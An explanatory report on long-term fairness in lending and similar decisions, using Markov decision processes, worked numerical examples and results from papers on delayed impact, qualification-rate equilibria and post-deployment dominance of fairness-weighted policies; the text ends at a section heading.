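# Long-term fairness in Markov decision processes: proof, simulation and the case for each

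## Fairness criteria, feedback loops and Markov decision processes

Long-term fairness is the study of how a series of decisions treats people, including how those decisions change their circumstances. In the usual example, a bank grants or refuses a loan based on the applicant's credit score. Repaying the loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, and the bank uses the new score when the borrower next applies. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google Research post about a toolkit for simulating such systems, notes that each repayment or default also moves the average score of the borrower's group in the same direction.

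A bank's lending decisions partly shape the pool of applicants it sees next year. Researchers call this a feedback loop, in which decisions change the population and the changed population shapes later decisions. Feedback loops also occur in policing. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, recount a finding that heavier initial policing of one area leads to more reported incidents there, which then draw more patrols. A rule that looks even-handed on this year's population can widen or narrow the gap between two groups over ten years, and a check on this year's data gives the same result in both cases.

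### Criteria for a single round

A static fairness criterion is a condition on one round of decisions, which an analyst checks on a fixed population. Two of these criteria turn up in nearly every paper on the subject, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state both. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the bank approves an applicant, $Y=1$ when the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group, 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

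$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1)$$

Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, that is, equal true positive rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=1)$$

It places no condition on applicants who would default.

Hardt and colleagues prefer equality of opportunity to demographic parity for two reasons. First, demographic parity allows a bank to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor wherever repayment rates differ. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a bank that approved exactly those people would have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, but it would fail demographic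 parity because its approval rates would be 80% and 40%.

Individual fairness starts from persons and not from group averages. In the version of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, there is a metric $d(x,y)$ that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and a randomised rule $M$ that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The rule is fair if

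$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

for every pair of people, where $D$ is a distance between distributions. With only two outcomes and the usual statistical distance this is easy to read: if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 0.1. Matching group rates do not secure this. A firm can meet its percentage for a group by serving the wrong members of it, even on purpose, and Dwork and colleagues list several such practices. The hard part is the metric. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they count justifying access to it among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

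### What a held-out test set cannot show

The usual way to check a rule is to apply it to held-out historical data and compare the groups' error rates. Srinivasan names two faults in this practice for systems with feedback.

The test set may be incomplete. For example, a lender's files record repayment only for people who got a loan. Outcomes recorded only for the people selected are called selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that parity among accepted applicants does not guarantee parity in the whole population.

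The other fault would remain even if the files were complete. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. If all three are yes-or-no variables, that distribution consists of eight probabilities. Two towns could have the same eight probabilities even if refused applicants carry on as before in one, while in the other refusal pushes them towards expensive credit and their finances worsen. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity give the same result for the banks in both towns this year, although the groups' finances diverge in only one. More data of the same kind would only make the estimates of the eight probabilities more precise.

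In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) distinguish two distributions. The pre-deployment distribution is the population in the historical data, and the post-deployment distribution is the population that results from a policy's decisions. Two policies that an analyst compared on the same data set will therefore face different populations once deployed. A setting is called performative when deploying a policy changes the behaviour or data it will encounter. Valdrighi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, observe that researchers still commonly judge the trade-off between performance and fairness on static historical data.

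Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating Eutopia* that a bank cannot simply try out its rules and watch what happens. They say that credit data sets are snapshots under one acceptance rule, with no repeated interaction and no change of policy, and that a live trial measuring long-term harm would have to deploy rules that the researchers expect to fail. They regard such a trial as ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. The alternative is to model how people change. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that nobody can foresee what a fairness criterion will do without a careful model of delayed outcomes.

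### The Markov decision process

The model that most of this literature uses is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, set one out with six parts:

- the states $s$, for instance an applicant's credit standing and group;
- the actions $a$, here to lend or to refuse;
- the initial distribution over states;
- the transition probabilities $P_{s,a,s'}$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ (also called the dynamics);
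- the reward $R_{s,a}$, here the bank's profit in that round;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, which makes a profit that arrives $t$ rounds from now count as $\gamma^t$ of the same profit today.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. This assumes that the state includes everything from the past that still affects the future. For example, if an old default still affects how a person will fare, the state has to include it.

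A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. For the policy that earns the most, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V_s = \max_a \Big( R_{s,a} + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{s,a,s'} V_{s'} \Big)$$

The most the bank can get from a state is this round's reward plus the discounted value of the person's next state, under the better of the two actions. A myopic policy leaves out the discounted value and maximises $R_{s,a}$ alone.

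Wen and colleagues add fairness to the Markov decision process by defining two rewards. One measures how things go for the decision-maker, and the other, the "agent reward", measures how they go for the individual, for example 1 for each round with a loan offer and 0 otherwise. A bank can therefore earn a high reward while agent rewards differ between groups. Demographic parity requires the expected discounted agent reward over the whole process to be the same, on average, for the majority and the minority.

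### A lending example with two states

A model with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Applicants are in state L (low) or state H (high), and everybody applies in every round. A loan to a person in H earns the bank 1 and leaves the person in H. A loan to a person in L costs the bank 1 and moves the person to H with probability $q = 0.5$. A person who gets no loan stays in the same state. The discount factor is 0.9.

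In state H, the bank lends and earns 1 every round, so $V_H = 1 + 0.9V_H$, which gives $V_H = 10$. Skipping the first round would lower this to 9.

In state L the two kinds of bank part ways. A myopic bank compares −1 for lending with 0 for refusing, and refuses. Refusal moves nobody, so the bank faces the same comparison in the next round and refuses again, for ever. A far-sighted bank that lends to people in L until they move up gets

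$$V_L = -1 + 0.9\,\big(q \cdot 10 + (1-q)\,V_L\big)$$

and solving for $V_L$ gives

$$V_L = \frac{-1 + 9q}{0.1 + 0.9q}$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is 3.5/0.55, or 6.36. Refusing for ever is worth 0, so the bank lends. A person in L takes two losing loans on average before moving up, and after that earns the bank 1 a round indefinitely.

The example can be extended to two groups, a better-off group in which 80% of people start in H and a worse-off group in which 40% do. Someone who gets a loan in every round receives 10 expected discounted loans, by the same sum as before. The myopic bank gives these loans only to people who start in H.

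| Per person | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted loans, myopic bank | 8 | 4 |
| Discounted loans, far-sighted bank | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted profit, myopic bank | 8 | 4 |
| Discounted profit, far-sighted bank | 9.27 | 7.82 |
| Share in H after three rounds, myopic bank | 80% | 40% |
| Share in H after three rounds, far-sighted bank | 97.5% | 92.5% |

In the first round, the far-sighted bank loses 0.2 per person in the worse-off group, while the myopic bank earns 0.4. The far-sighted bank draws level in the second round and is ahead from the third.

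Neither static criterion shows whether lending could close the gap between the groups. If people in H count as qualified, the myopic bank approves every qualified applicant in both groups. It therefore satisfies equality of opportunity in every round, even though 60% of the worse-off group never get a loan and the gap of 40 percentage points between the groups never closes. The bank does violate demographic parity, since its approval rates are 80% and 40%. But those rates would be the same if loans did nothing for people in L, in which case lending could not close the gap.

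The far-sighted bank in this example lends to people in L only because it is profitable, so patience does not guarantee fairness. $V_L$ is positive only when $q$ is above 1/9. At $q = 0.05$, lending to L is worth −3.79, both banks refuse, and the groups get 8 and 4 loans whichever bank they deal with. Equal treatment would then require a constraint, and the bank would lose money by complying. The discount factor matters too. At $q = 0.5$, a bank whose $\gamma$ is below 2/3 also refuses people in L. The myopic bank's records contain no loans to anyone in L, so nobody could tell from them whether $q$ is 0.05 or 0.5.

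### One applicant or a whole population

As in the example, the state in Wen and colleagues' lending model belongs to one person. It is a pair of numbers $(\alpha, \beta)$ that summarizes the bank's belief about an applicant's chance of repaying. A repaid loan adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a default adds 1 to $\beta$. A refusal adds an amount $\tau$ to $\beta$, because a rejected applicant may resort to more expensive loans and become less able to repay.

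The state can also be the distribution of the whole population. In the two-state example this would be the pair (0.8, 0.4), the share of each group that is in H. Often the individual and population descriptions are interchangeable. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow a quantity that is both the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group is qualified and the group's qualification rate. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, note that their model of one random individual also describes a finite population whose members all face the policy for their group.

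The equivalence needs care when the decision about one person depends on other people's states, as it easily can under a group criterion. Suppose the bank in the example must satisfy demographic parity in every round. It lends to everyone in H and to enough people in L from the worse-off group to bring that group's approval rate to 80% as well. Out of every 100 people in that group, 40 are in H, so the bank must approve 40 of the 60 in L, which gives each of them a two-thirds chance of a loan. Half of those 40 borrowers then move up, leaving 60 people in H and 40 in L, and the bank now needs to approve only 20 of the 40. For someone still in L, the chance of a loan has fallen from two thirds to a half, and it falls to a third in the next round, though nothing about that person has changed. No fixed rule that depends only on the applicant's own state can reproduce this. The model's state must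 include the group shares, or at least the policy must change from round to round.

Zhang and colleagues find the same thing in a more general form. In their model, a bank maximises its immediate profit under a fairness constraint, and the score an applicant must reach depends on the current qualification rates of both groups. Their analysis therefore tracks those two rates.

Other formulations fall in between. In Palit and colleagues' model, the state is the whole cohort of applicants who arrive in a round, with their features, groups and requested loans, and the action is a list of approvals and refusals. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) represents each group as its own MDP, and these MDPs run in parallel with shared states and actions. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the bank sees one sampled applicant at a time, but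 each loan shifts the distribution of features in the population.

A population-level state makes it possible to write down goals such as "equal shares of both groups in H". *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, by Yin, Raab and colleagues, treats equitable population states as a target of this kind, which static formulations of fairness cannot incorporate. The state space is much larger, however, because each group's share in H can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas one person's two states are easy to enumerate. Real applicants also have more than two states, which makes it larger still.

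### How anyone could know

We can solve the two-state example in a few lines because it is small and $q$ is given. For anything closer to a real bank, how to determine what a policy does to fairness over many rounds is an open question, which the rest of this report examines.

Mathematical analysis uses dynamics simple enough to prove what will happen, either after one round of decisions or in the long run, as Zhang and colleagues do for the qualification rates at which groups settle. Simulation uses richer dynamics and runs a policy through many rounds; *FairSense* (2025) describes this as a type of "what-if" analysis. A third approach, used by Wen and colleagues, is to make fairness over time a constraint and compute or learn the policy with the highest reward that satisfies it. Work on fairness to individuals uses the same tools but compares the treatment of individual people or single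 actions rather than group averages.

Researchers freely combine proof and simulation. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), for instance, proves its results in a deliberately simple model with binary assumptions, then drops those assumptions in a simulation to test whether the results still hold. Whichever method researchers use, they have to decide what should be equal and over what period, and they need a source for their version of $q$.

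## The case for mathematical analysis: one round of decisions

The main argument for proof is that a theorem holds for every population that meets its assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only the populations someone chose to simulate. The proof also shows what determines whether a rule helps or harms. For a lending rule, it is how likely borrowers who only just qualify are to repay.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean, Rolf, Simchowitz and Hardt analyse a model in which a bank makes one round of lending decisions, borrowers repay or default, and their scores change once. They compare a bank that only maximises profit with banks that maximise profit subject to demographic parity or equality of opportunity.

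### Two break-even points

An applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score. The bank sets a threshold for each group and lends to everybody above it. Liu and colleagues note that separate thresholds may face legal challenges, but that some of the criteria generally require them.

Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, while repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default takes off 150. The expected profit and the expected score change from a loan are then

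$$u(x) = \rho(x) - 4\,(1-\rho(x)) = 5\rho(x) - 4$$

$$\Delta(x) = 75\rho(x) - 150\,(1-\rho(x)) = 225\rho(x) - 150$$

The bank breaks even on average when the repayment probability is 0.8, and the borrower's expected score stays the same when it is 2/3. A loan to somebody who repays with probability 0.9 earns the bank 0.5 on average and raises the expected score by 52.5 points. At 0.75, the bank loses 0.25 on average, but the borrower still gains 18.75 points. At 0.6, the bank loses 1 and the borrower loses 15 points. A profit-maximising bank therefore refuses applicants with repayment probabilities between 2/3 and 0.8, even though a loan would help them on average. A fairness criterion that leads the bank to lend to these applicants does some good, but it does harm if it leads the bank to lend to people with probabilities well below 2/3.

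Liu and colleagues assume this order of the two break-even points. They require every loan with a positive expected profit to also raise the borrower's expected score, because a bank loses the whole sum in a default and earns only interest on a repayment. Under this assumption, they prove that maximising profit never lowers a group's mean score. If the bank lost only 1 in a default, it would lend down to a repayment probability of 0.5, and its loans to people between 0.5 and 2/3 would lower their scores on average.

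### The outcome curve

The expected change in the mean score of group $j$ is

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that the bank lends to them. People without a loan contribute nothing, because the model takes the average effect of a refusal to be zero.

For a given number of loans, lending to the highest scorers maximizes both the bank's profit and the group's mean score. A policy is therefore defined by one number per group, the selection rate $\beta$, which is the share of the group that gets a loan. The outcome curve plots $\Delta\mu_j$ against $\beta$. Its slope at any point is $\Delta(x)$ for the next person to get a loan, so the curve rises while that person's repayment probability is above 2/3 and falls once it is below.

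An invented group A shows the shape. It consists of five equal parts, whose members repay with probability 0.9, 0.75, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Selection rate | Repayment probability of the last fifth added | Change in group's mean score | Bank's profit per group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +10.5 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.75 | +14.25 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.7 | +15.75 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 0.5 | +8.25 | −0.35 |
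| 100% | 0.3 | −8.25 | −0.85 |

A profit-maximising bank lends to 20% of the group, which raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues compare every other policy with this one. If the bank lends to between 20% and 74% of the group, the mean score rises by more than 10.5 points, which they call relative improvement. From 74% to 90%, the score rises by less than 10.5 points, which is relative harm. Above 90% it falls, which is active harm. Lending to less than 20% is also relative harm, because the bank withholds loans that would have benefited both it and the group.

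### Where the fairness criteria land

Demographic parity ties both groups to one selection rate. The bank raises that rate as long as the next person from each group, weighted by group size, brings in a profit overall:

$$g_A\,u(x_A) + g_B\,u(x_B) > 0$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' shares of the population, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the scores of the next people in line. If A is a small group, its losses add little to the bank's total, so the bank would rather make many bad loans in A than give up good ones in B.

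Suppose the five parts of group B repay with probability 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.9 and 0.84, so a profit-maximising bank lends to all of them. The table gives A's selection rate and mean score change under each criterion.

| Group A's share of the population | Profit maximisation | Demographic parity | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20%, +10.5 | 60%, +15.75 | 60%, +15.75 |
| 20% | 20%, +10.5 | 80%, +8.25 | 69%, +12.3 |
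| 5% | 20%, +10.5 | 100%, −8.25 | 80%, +8.25 |

Each person's repayment probability is the same in every row. Demographic parity brings group A to the top of its outcome curve when A is half of the population, but causes A active harm when it is a twentieth of the population.

Liu and colleagues prove this in general. If the profit-maximising bank selects B at a higher rate than A, and A is not already past the peak of its curve, demographic parity brings relative improvement for some range of A's share of the population. If lending to A at B's profit-maximising rate would lower A's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm when A's share is below some threshold. They prove matching results for equality of opportunity, replacing B's selection rate with the rate that would give A the same true positive rate as B.

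In the example, equality of opportunity is less harmful than demographic parity. Liu and colleagues prove that when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted down, equality of opportunity avoids active harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it. They also find cases where the reverse is true, and conclude that no general rule can rank the two criteria.

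Equality of opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30% of group A repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05, while half of group B repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. A profit-maximising bank lends to 30% of A and 50% of B. It reaches 89% of the people in A who would repay but only 56% of those in B, because A's good borrowers are easier to identify. If A is a minority, the most profitable way to equalise these percentages is to cut lending in A from 30% to 19%, and the people who lose their loans would have repaid with probability 0.95. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that the profit-maximising bank selects at the lower rate.

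If the bank systematically underestimates group A's scores, it lends too little to A, with or without a constraint. The profit-maximising bank is then further from the peak of A's true outcome curve, so both criteria are more likely to help A by increasing lending.

### The credit score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, who made up 18% and 82% of the population. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the following 18 to 24 months. The score changes were +75 and −150, as above. To match the data, they let the probability of repayment at a given score differ by race.

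When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the expected mean score of the Black group. Profit maximisation and equality of opportunity both raised it, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the policies caused active harm.

The invented groups help to explain the second result, because they show that a constraint can do more good when the bank is more cautious without it. A loss of 10 raises the bank's break-even point to 10/11, or 0.91, so the profit-maximising bank lends to nobody in group A and the group's mean score does not change. With A at 20% of the population, demographic parity gives loans to 40% of A and raises the group's mean score by 14.25 points.

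The scores and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the score changes: +75 for repayment and −150 for default. These values set the borrower's break-even repayment probability at 2/3. With a smaller penalty for default, the same loans under demographic parity could have raised the Black group's mean score. The experiment does show that active harm can occur with real score distributions and moderate assumptions, not only in specially built examples.

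### Aiming at the outcome itself

If a bank or regulator knows $\Delta(x)$ well enough to predict harm, it could skip the fairness criterion and maximise the group's mean score directly, subject to a cap on lost profit. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy is again a threshold. The bank lends until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the cap on lost profit. For group A above, the calculation doesn't involve group B, and it gives a selection rate of 40% with a cap of 0.05 per group member and 60% with a cap of 0.15. Raising the cap further changes nothing, because 60% is the peak.

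Several of the same researchers developed this idea further. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person an expected profit $p$ and an expected change in welfare $w$, and select everybody for whom

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,w \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much welfare counts. In the lending example, if 75 score points count as much as one unit of profit, equal weights move the cut-off from a repayment probability of 0.8 to 0.75. With estimated scores, the loss compared with perfect knowledge is at most the average error in $p$ times $(1-\alpha)$ plus the average error in $w$ times $\alpha$. A bank that predicts profit well and welfare badly can therefore bound what its ignorance costs. Rolf and colleagues also show that fairness-constrained policies with a threshold per group are special cases of this scheme, so a parity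 constraint amounts to an implicit choice of welfare weights.

### When the fairer policy is also better for the bank

So far the bank pays for fairness and the open question is whether the group benefits. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues examine the bank's side of the bargain after scores have changed. They suppose that the bank and its applicants choose a policy from a menu, each item of which minimises

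$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{bank's loss} + \lambda\cdot\text{unfairness}$$

on historical data. The fairness weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only the bank's loss counts, to 1. On the historical data every item involves a trade-off, since less unfairness means a larger loss. That trade-off may disappear after deployment. One weight "post-deployment dominates" another if its policy does at least as well on both counts, and strictly better on one, when the researchers evaluate each policy on the population it has produced.

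The main theorem gives a condition under which every sufficiently small weight on fairness is worse for both sides than some larger weight. The condition concerns an applicant from the disadvantaged group who is exactly at the bank's break-even point. It holds if accepting this applicant leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the bank less than the state they would be in after a refusal.

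The condition is easy to meet for a bank that counts only the results of loans it makes. For the applicant with a repayment probability of 0.8, the first loan earns nothing on average. If repaying it raises the probability to 0.9, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.5. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round, whereas refusing is worth nothing. Any rise in repayment probability after a repaid loan makes this value positive.

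The comparison evaluates each policy only on the changed population, so it leaves out the first round's losses. The omission hardly matters if the threshold is lowered slightly, because the extra borrowers are close to break-even, but it could matter if the threshold is lowered a lot.

The conditions for dominance also depend on how one measures unfairness. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, means reducing the loss of the group that fares worst, while egalitarian fairness means reducing the gap between the groups. A higher Rawlsian weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate, so the condition above suffices when all refusals count equally against the bank. A higher egalitarian weight can also lead the bank to narrow the gap by refusing people in the advantaged group, some of whom would have become better customers. Dominance then requires that the bank's gain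 on one group exceed its loss on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one, which would open a gap in the opposite direction.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same credit data, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% Black and 88% white. Repayment raised an applicant's credit score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and, unlike in the earlier experiment, refusal lowered it by 50. A default cost the bank five times what a repayment earned. The threshold for white applicants stayed near 600 under Rawlsian fairness but rose to 700 under egalitarian fairness at a weight of about 0.4. In the egalitarian case, the extra loss on the white majority outweighed the gain on Black applicants, so the bank's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

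They also varied the reward for repayment, under Rawlsian fairness. The profit-maximising threshold for Black applicants was about 655 in each case.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights below this are dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

Putting weight on fairness benefits both sides more when a repaid loan helps the borrower more. The weights don't translate directly into money, because the researchers rescaled the two objectives to a common range before combining them. The repayment data violate the theorem's assumption that a higher score always means a higher repayment probability. Valdrighi and colleagues left the data unchanged to test whether the result would still hold, and it did.

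### Gains in accuracy from worse applicants

In this analysis, a gain for the bank does not show that its borrowers are better off. The risk of assuming so is greatest when the bank measures its loss by accuracy, counting as errors both loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid.

Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1, so the break-even point is 0.5. Suppose also that repaying a loan leaves an applicant's repayment probability unchanged, while defaulting cuts it from 0.5 to 0.2. If the bank refuses an applicant at 0.5, that person stays at 0.5, and the bank's expected error next time is 0.5. If the bank lends, half of such applicants repay and stay at 0.5. The other half default and drop to 0.2, where the bank refuses them and is wrong 20% of the time. The average expected error falls to 0.35. The bank's predictions improve because its loans made some applicants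 less likely to repay, and therefore easier to classify.

Valdrighi and colleagues reproduced this with the credit data by setting the gain from repayment and the effect of refusal to zero and keeping the 150-point penalty. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants became less qualified on average, but the accuracy-based loss still improved, and small fairness weights counted as dominated. A loss based only on the loans made was never lower than under the profit-maximising policy, although the decisions being evaluated were the same for both losses.

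The measure of unfairness can mislead in a similar way. If it counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, and refusal hurts an applicant's prospects more than default does, a bank can lower its measured unfairness by refusing people until they no longer qualify. Checking whether scores rise or fall guards against both problems. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, an extra loan raises the expected score only when the probability of repayment is above 2/3, regardless of changes in the bank's loss or the gap in acceptance rates.

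### One update of the population

Both analyses follow the population through a single update, a framework that Gohar and colleagues call "one-step feedback" and distinguish from work on many rounds. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that designers of a lending system usually know when it will be reviewed and perhaps redesigned, and that over longer periods the wider economy may affect scores more than the bank's decisions do. The model can be applied repeatedly, and other researchers have since simulated it over many rounds. Valdrighi and colleagues list the extension to several rounds as future work.

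A single update can make a policy look worse than it is if the benefits take time to appear, as with the far-sighted bank's policy in the two-state example. It can also make a policy look better than it is. After one round of demographic parity, the scores in group A have changed, so the bank faces a new outcome curve and chooses a new selection rate. A group that gained 15.75 points in the first round might keep gaining, settle below the other group, or fall back, and the sign of the first change does not determine which.

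## The case for mathematical analysis: many rounds of decisions

When decisions repeat, mathematical analysis can show where two groups end up without tracing every round. It usually does this by finding an equilibrium, a state of the population that the next round of decisions leaves unchanged. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) notes that measures of long-term fairness typically compare the groups' qualification at equilibrium.

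### How a group's qualification rate changes

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the bank cannot see whether an applicant would repay, only a score that tends to be higher for those who would. This hidden state makes the model a partially observed MDP. The bank is myopic and resets its thresholds each round, either freely or subject to demographic parity or equality of opportunity.

Applicants learn the decision, and their qualification may then change. $T_{yd}$ is the probability that someone with present qualification $y$ (1 if qualified, 0 if not) who receives decision $d$ (1 for acceptance, 0 for refusal) is qualified in the next round. Each probability reflects everything that happens between rounds, such as a person's effort, how burdensome that effort is and how much support the community gives. The probabilities can differ between groups but stay fixed over time.

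Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of a group that is qualified, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the bank's acceptance rates among its qualified and unqualified members. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)(1-a_0)\,T_{00} + (1-\alpha_t)\,a_0\,T_{01} + \alpha_t(1-a_1)\,T_{10} + \alpha_t\,a_1\,T_{11}$$

The sum has one term for each of four cases: unqualified and refused, unqualified and accepted, qualified and refused, and qualified and accepted. Suppose half of a group is qualified, the bank accepts 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified, and the probabilities of being qualified in the next round are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, in the same order. The terms are then 0.035, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.28, so 44% of the group is qualified in the next round. The bank resets its threshold for this less qualified group, which changes the acceptance rates too.

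Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds vary continuously with the qualification rates and every $T_{yd}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. They need a unique equilibrium to compare fairness criteria, and they can guarantee one when acceptance and refusal lead to similar enough chances of qualification.

### Why one criterion can narrow or widen the gap

A loan may give a borrower resources and encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also leave the borrower with less reason to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation". The leg-up effect dominates if acceptance raises people's chance of being qualified next time, whether or not they are qualified now, and lack of motivation dominates if acceptance lowers that chance in both cases.

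Suppose qualified people have the same distribution of scores in groups A and B, and so do unqualified people, but people in A find it easier to become or stay qualified. A smaller share of B is then qualified, so a person in B with a given score is less likely to be qualified than a person in A with the same score, and an unconstrained bank sets a higher threshold for B. Equality of opportunity forces the bank to use one threshold for both groups, so it accepts more people in B and fewer in A. Demographic parity pushes B's threshold below A's. The extra acceptances in B raise its qualification rate and narrow the gap between the groups if being accepted makes people more likely to be qualified later, but lower the rate and widen the gap if it makes them less likely to be. Zhang and colleagues prove this for both criteria, and that B's qualification rate never overtakes A's in either case.

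One of their settings, which we can solve numerically, shows how large the effect can be. The groups are equal in size, the bank loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and the chances of being qualified in the next round are as follows.

| Present state and decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, refused | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Qualified, refused | 0.5 | 0.5 |
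| Qualified, accepted | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The groups settle at these qualification rates:

| Bank's policy | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 78.4% | 25.5% | 53 |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.7% | 34.1% | 39 |
| Demographic parity | 68.0% | 40.9% | 27 |

Demographic parity roughly halves the gap. About 15 points of this come from B's gain and 10 from A's loss.

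Zhang and colleagues also drew 18 sets of transition probabilities at random, nine in which acceptance weakened qualification and nine in which it strengthened it. All 18 results agreed with the theorem. In one set where acceptance weakened qualification, the gap was 18 points without a constraint, 21 under equality of opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. In one where acceptance strengthened it, the corresponding gaps were 61, 49 and 36 points. Sometimes the change was tiny, as in a set where demographic parity reduced the gap only from 18.2 points to 17.7.

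The theorem does not cover mixed cases, such as when a loan helps unqualified people improve but makes qualified people complacent. In these cases, small changes in the numbers can reverse the result, and Zhang and colleagues offer no general ranking.

### What thresholds cannot do

In the example, 62.5% of group B would end up qualified if the bank accepted everyone in the group, and 17% would if it refused everyone. For A the range is 44% to 83%. These ranges overlap, so the bank could bring both groups to, for example, 60% by setting a suitable threshold for each. Zhang and colleagues prove that no threshold policy can equalise two groups whose ranges do not overlap. Somebody then has to change the transition probabilities, for instance by training borrowers or supporting people after a refusal. Raising any of the four probabilities raises the group's equilibrium rate.

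A bank can also keep a fairness criterion and lend more. Where the leg-up effect dominates, setting thresholds below the most profitable ones raises both groups' equilibrium rates. The bank makes less profit in the current round, but not necessarily in total.

### Groups with different score distributions

Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which two groups, A and B, respond to decisions in the same way but have different score distributions. Qualified people score alike in both groups, but unqualified people tend to score lower in B. If a repaid loan earns enough relative to the cost of a default, the bank sets its thresholds at fairly low scores. At those scores, someone in B is less likely to be qualified than someone in A with the same score, so the bank sets a higher threshold for B. If loans help people, B then settles at a lower qualification rate because fewer of its members get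 them.

Equality of opportunity always narrows this gap, but B stays behind. Demographic parity either narrows the gap or puts B ahead. In nine random draws, demographic parity nearly removed the gap, in one case reducing it from 26 points to 0.2. In five of the nine, it put B ahead by less than 0.1 points.

A fairness criterion can also create a gap. If two groups have different score distributions but would settle at the same qualification rate under a profit-maximising bank, imposing either criterion makes them settle at different rates.

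Zhang and colleagues then applied the update to the credit score data from the previous section, starting from repayment rates of 34% for Black and 76% for white borrowers. The data do not show how people respond to loans, so the researchers chose the transition probabilities. When these were the same for both groups, demographic parity generally led to nearly equal repayment rates. Equality of opportunity did less well. If refused applicants who would have repaid were unlikely to stay qualified, it made inequality worse as loans became more helpful to unqualified borrowers.

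A system may also never settle, even if it has an equilibrium. In one simulation with data on reoffending, the decision was whether to jail a defendant, and the tracked rate was the share who reoffend. If jail lowers that rate, a high rate leads to more jailing, which brings the rate down. Fewer defendants are then jailed, and the rate rises again. Of 125 settings in which jail had this effect, 29% oscillated.

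### A vicious cycle that only demographic parity breaks

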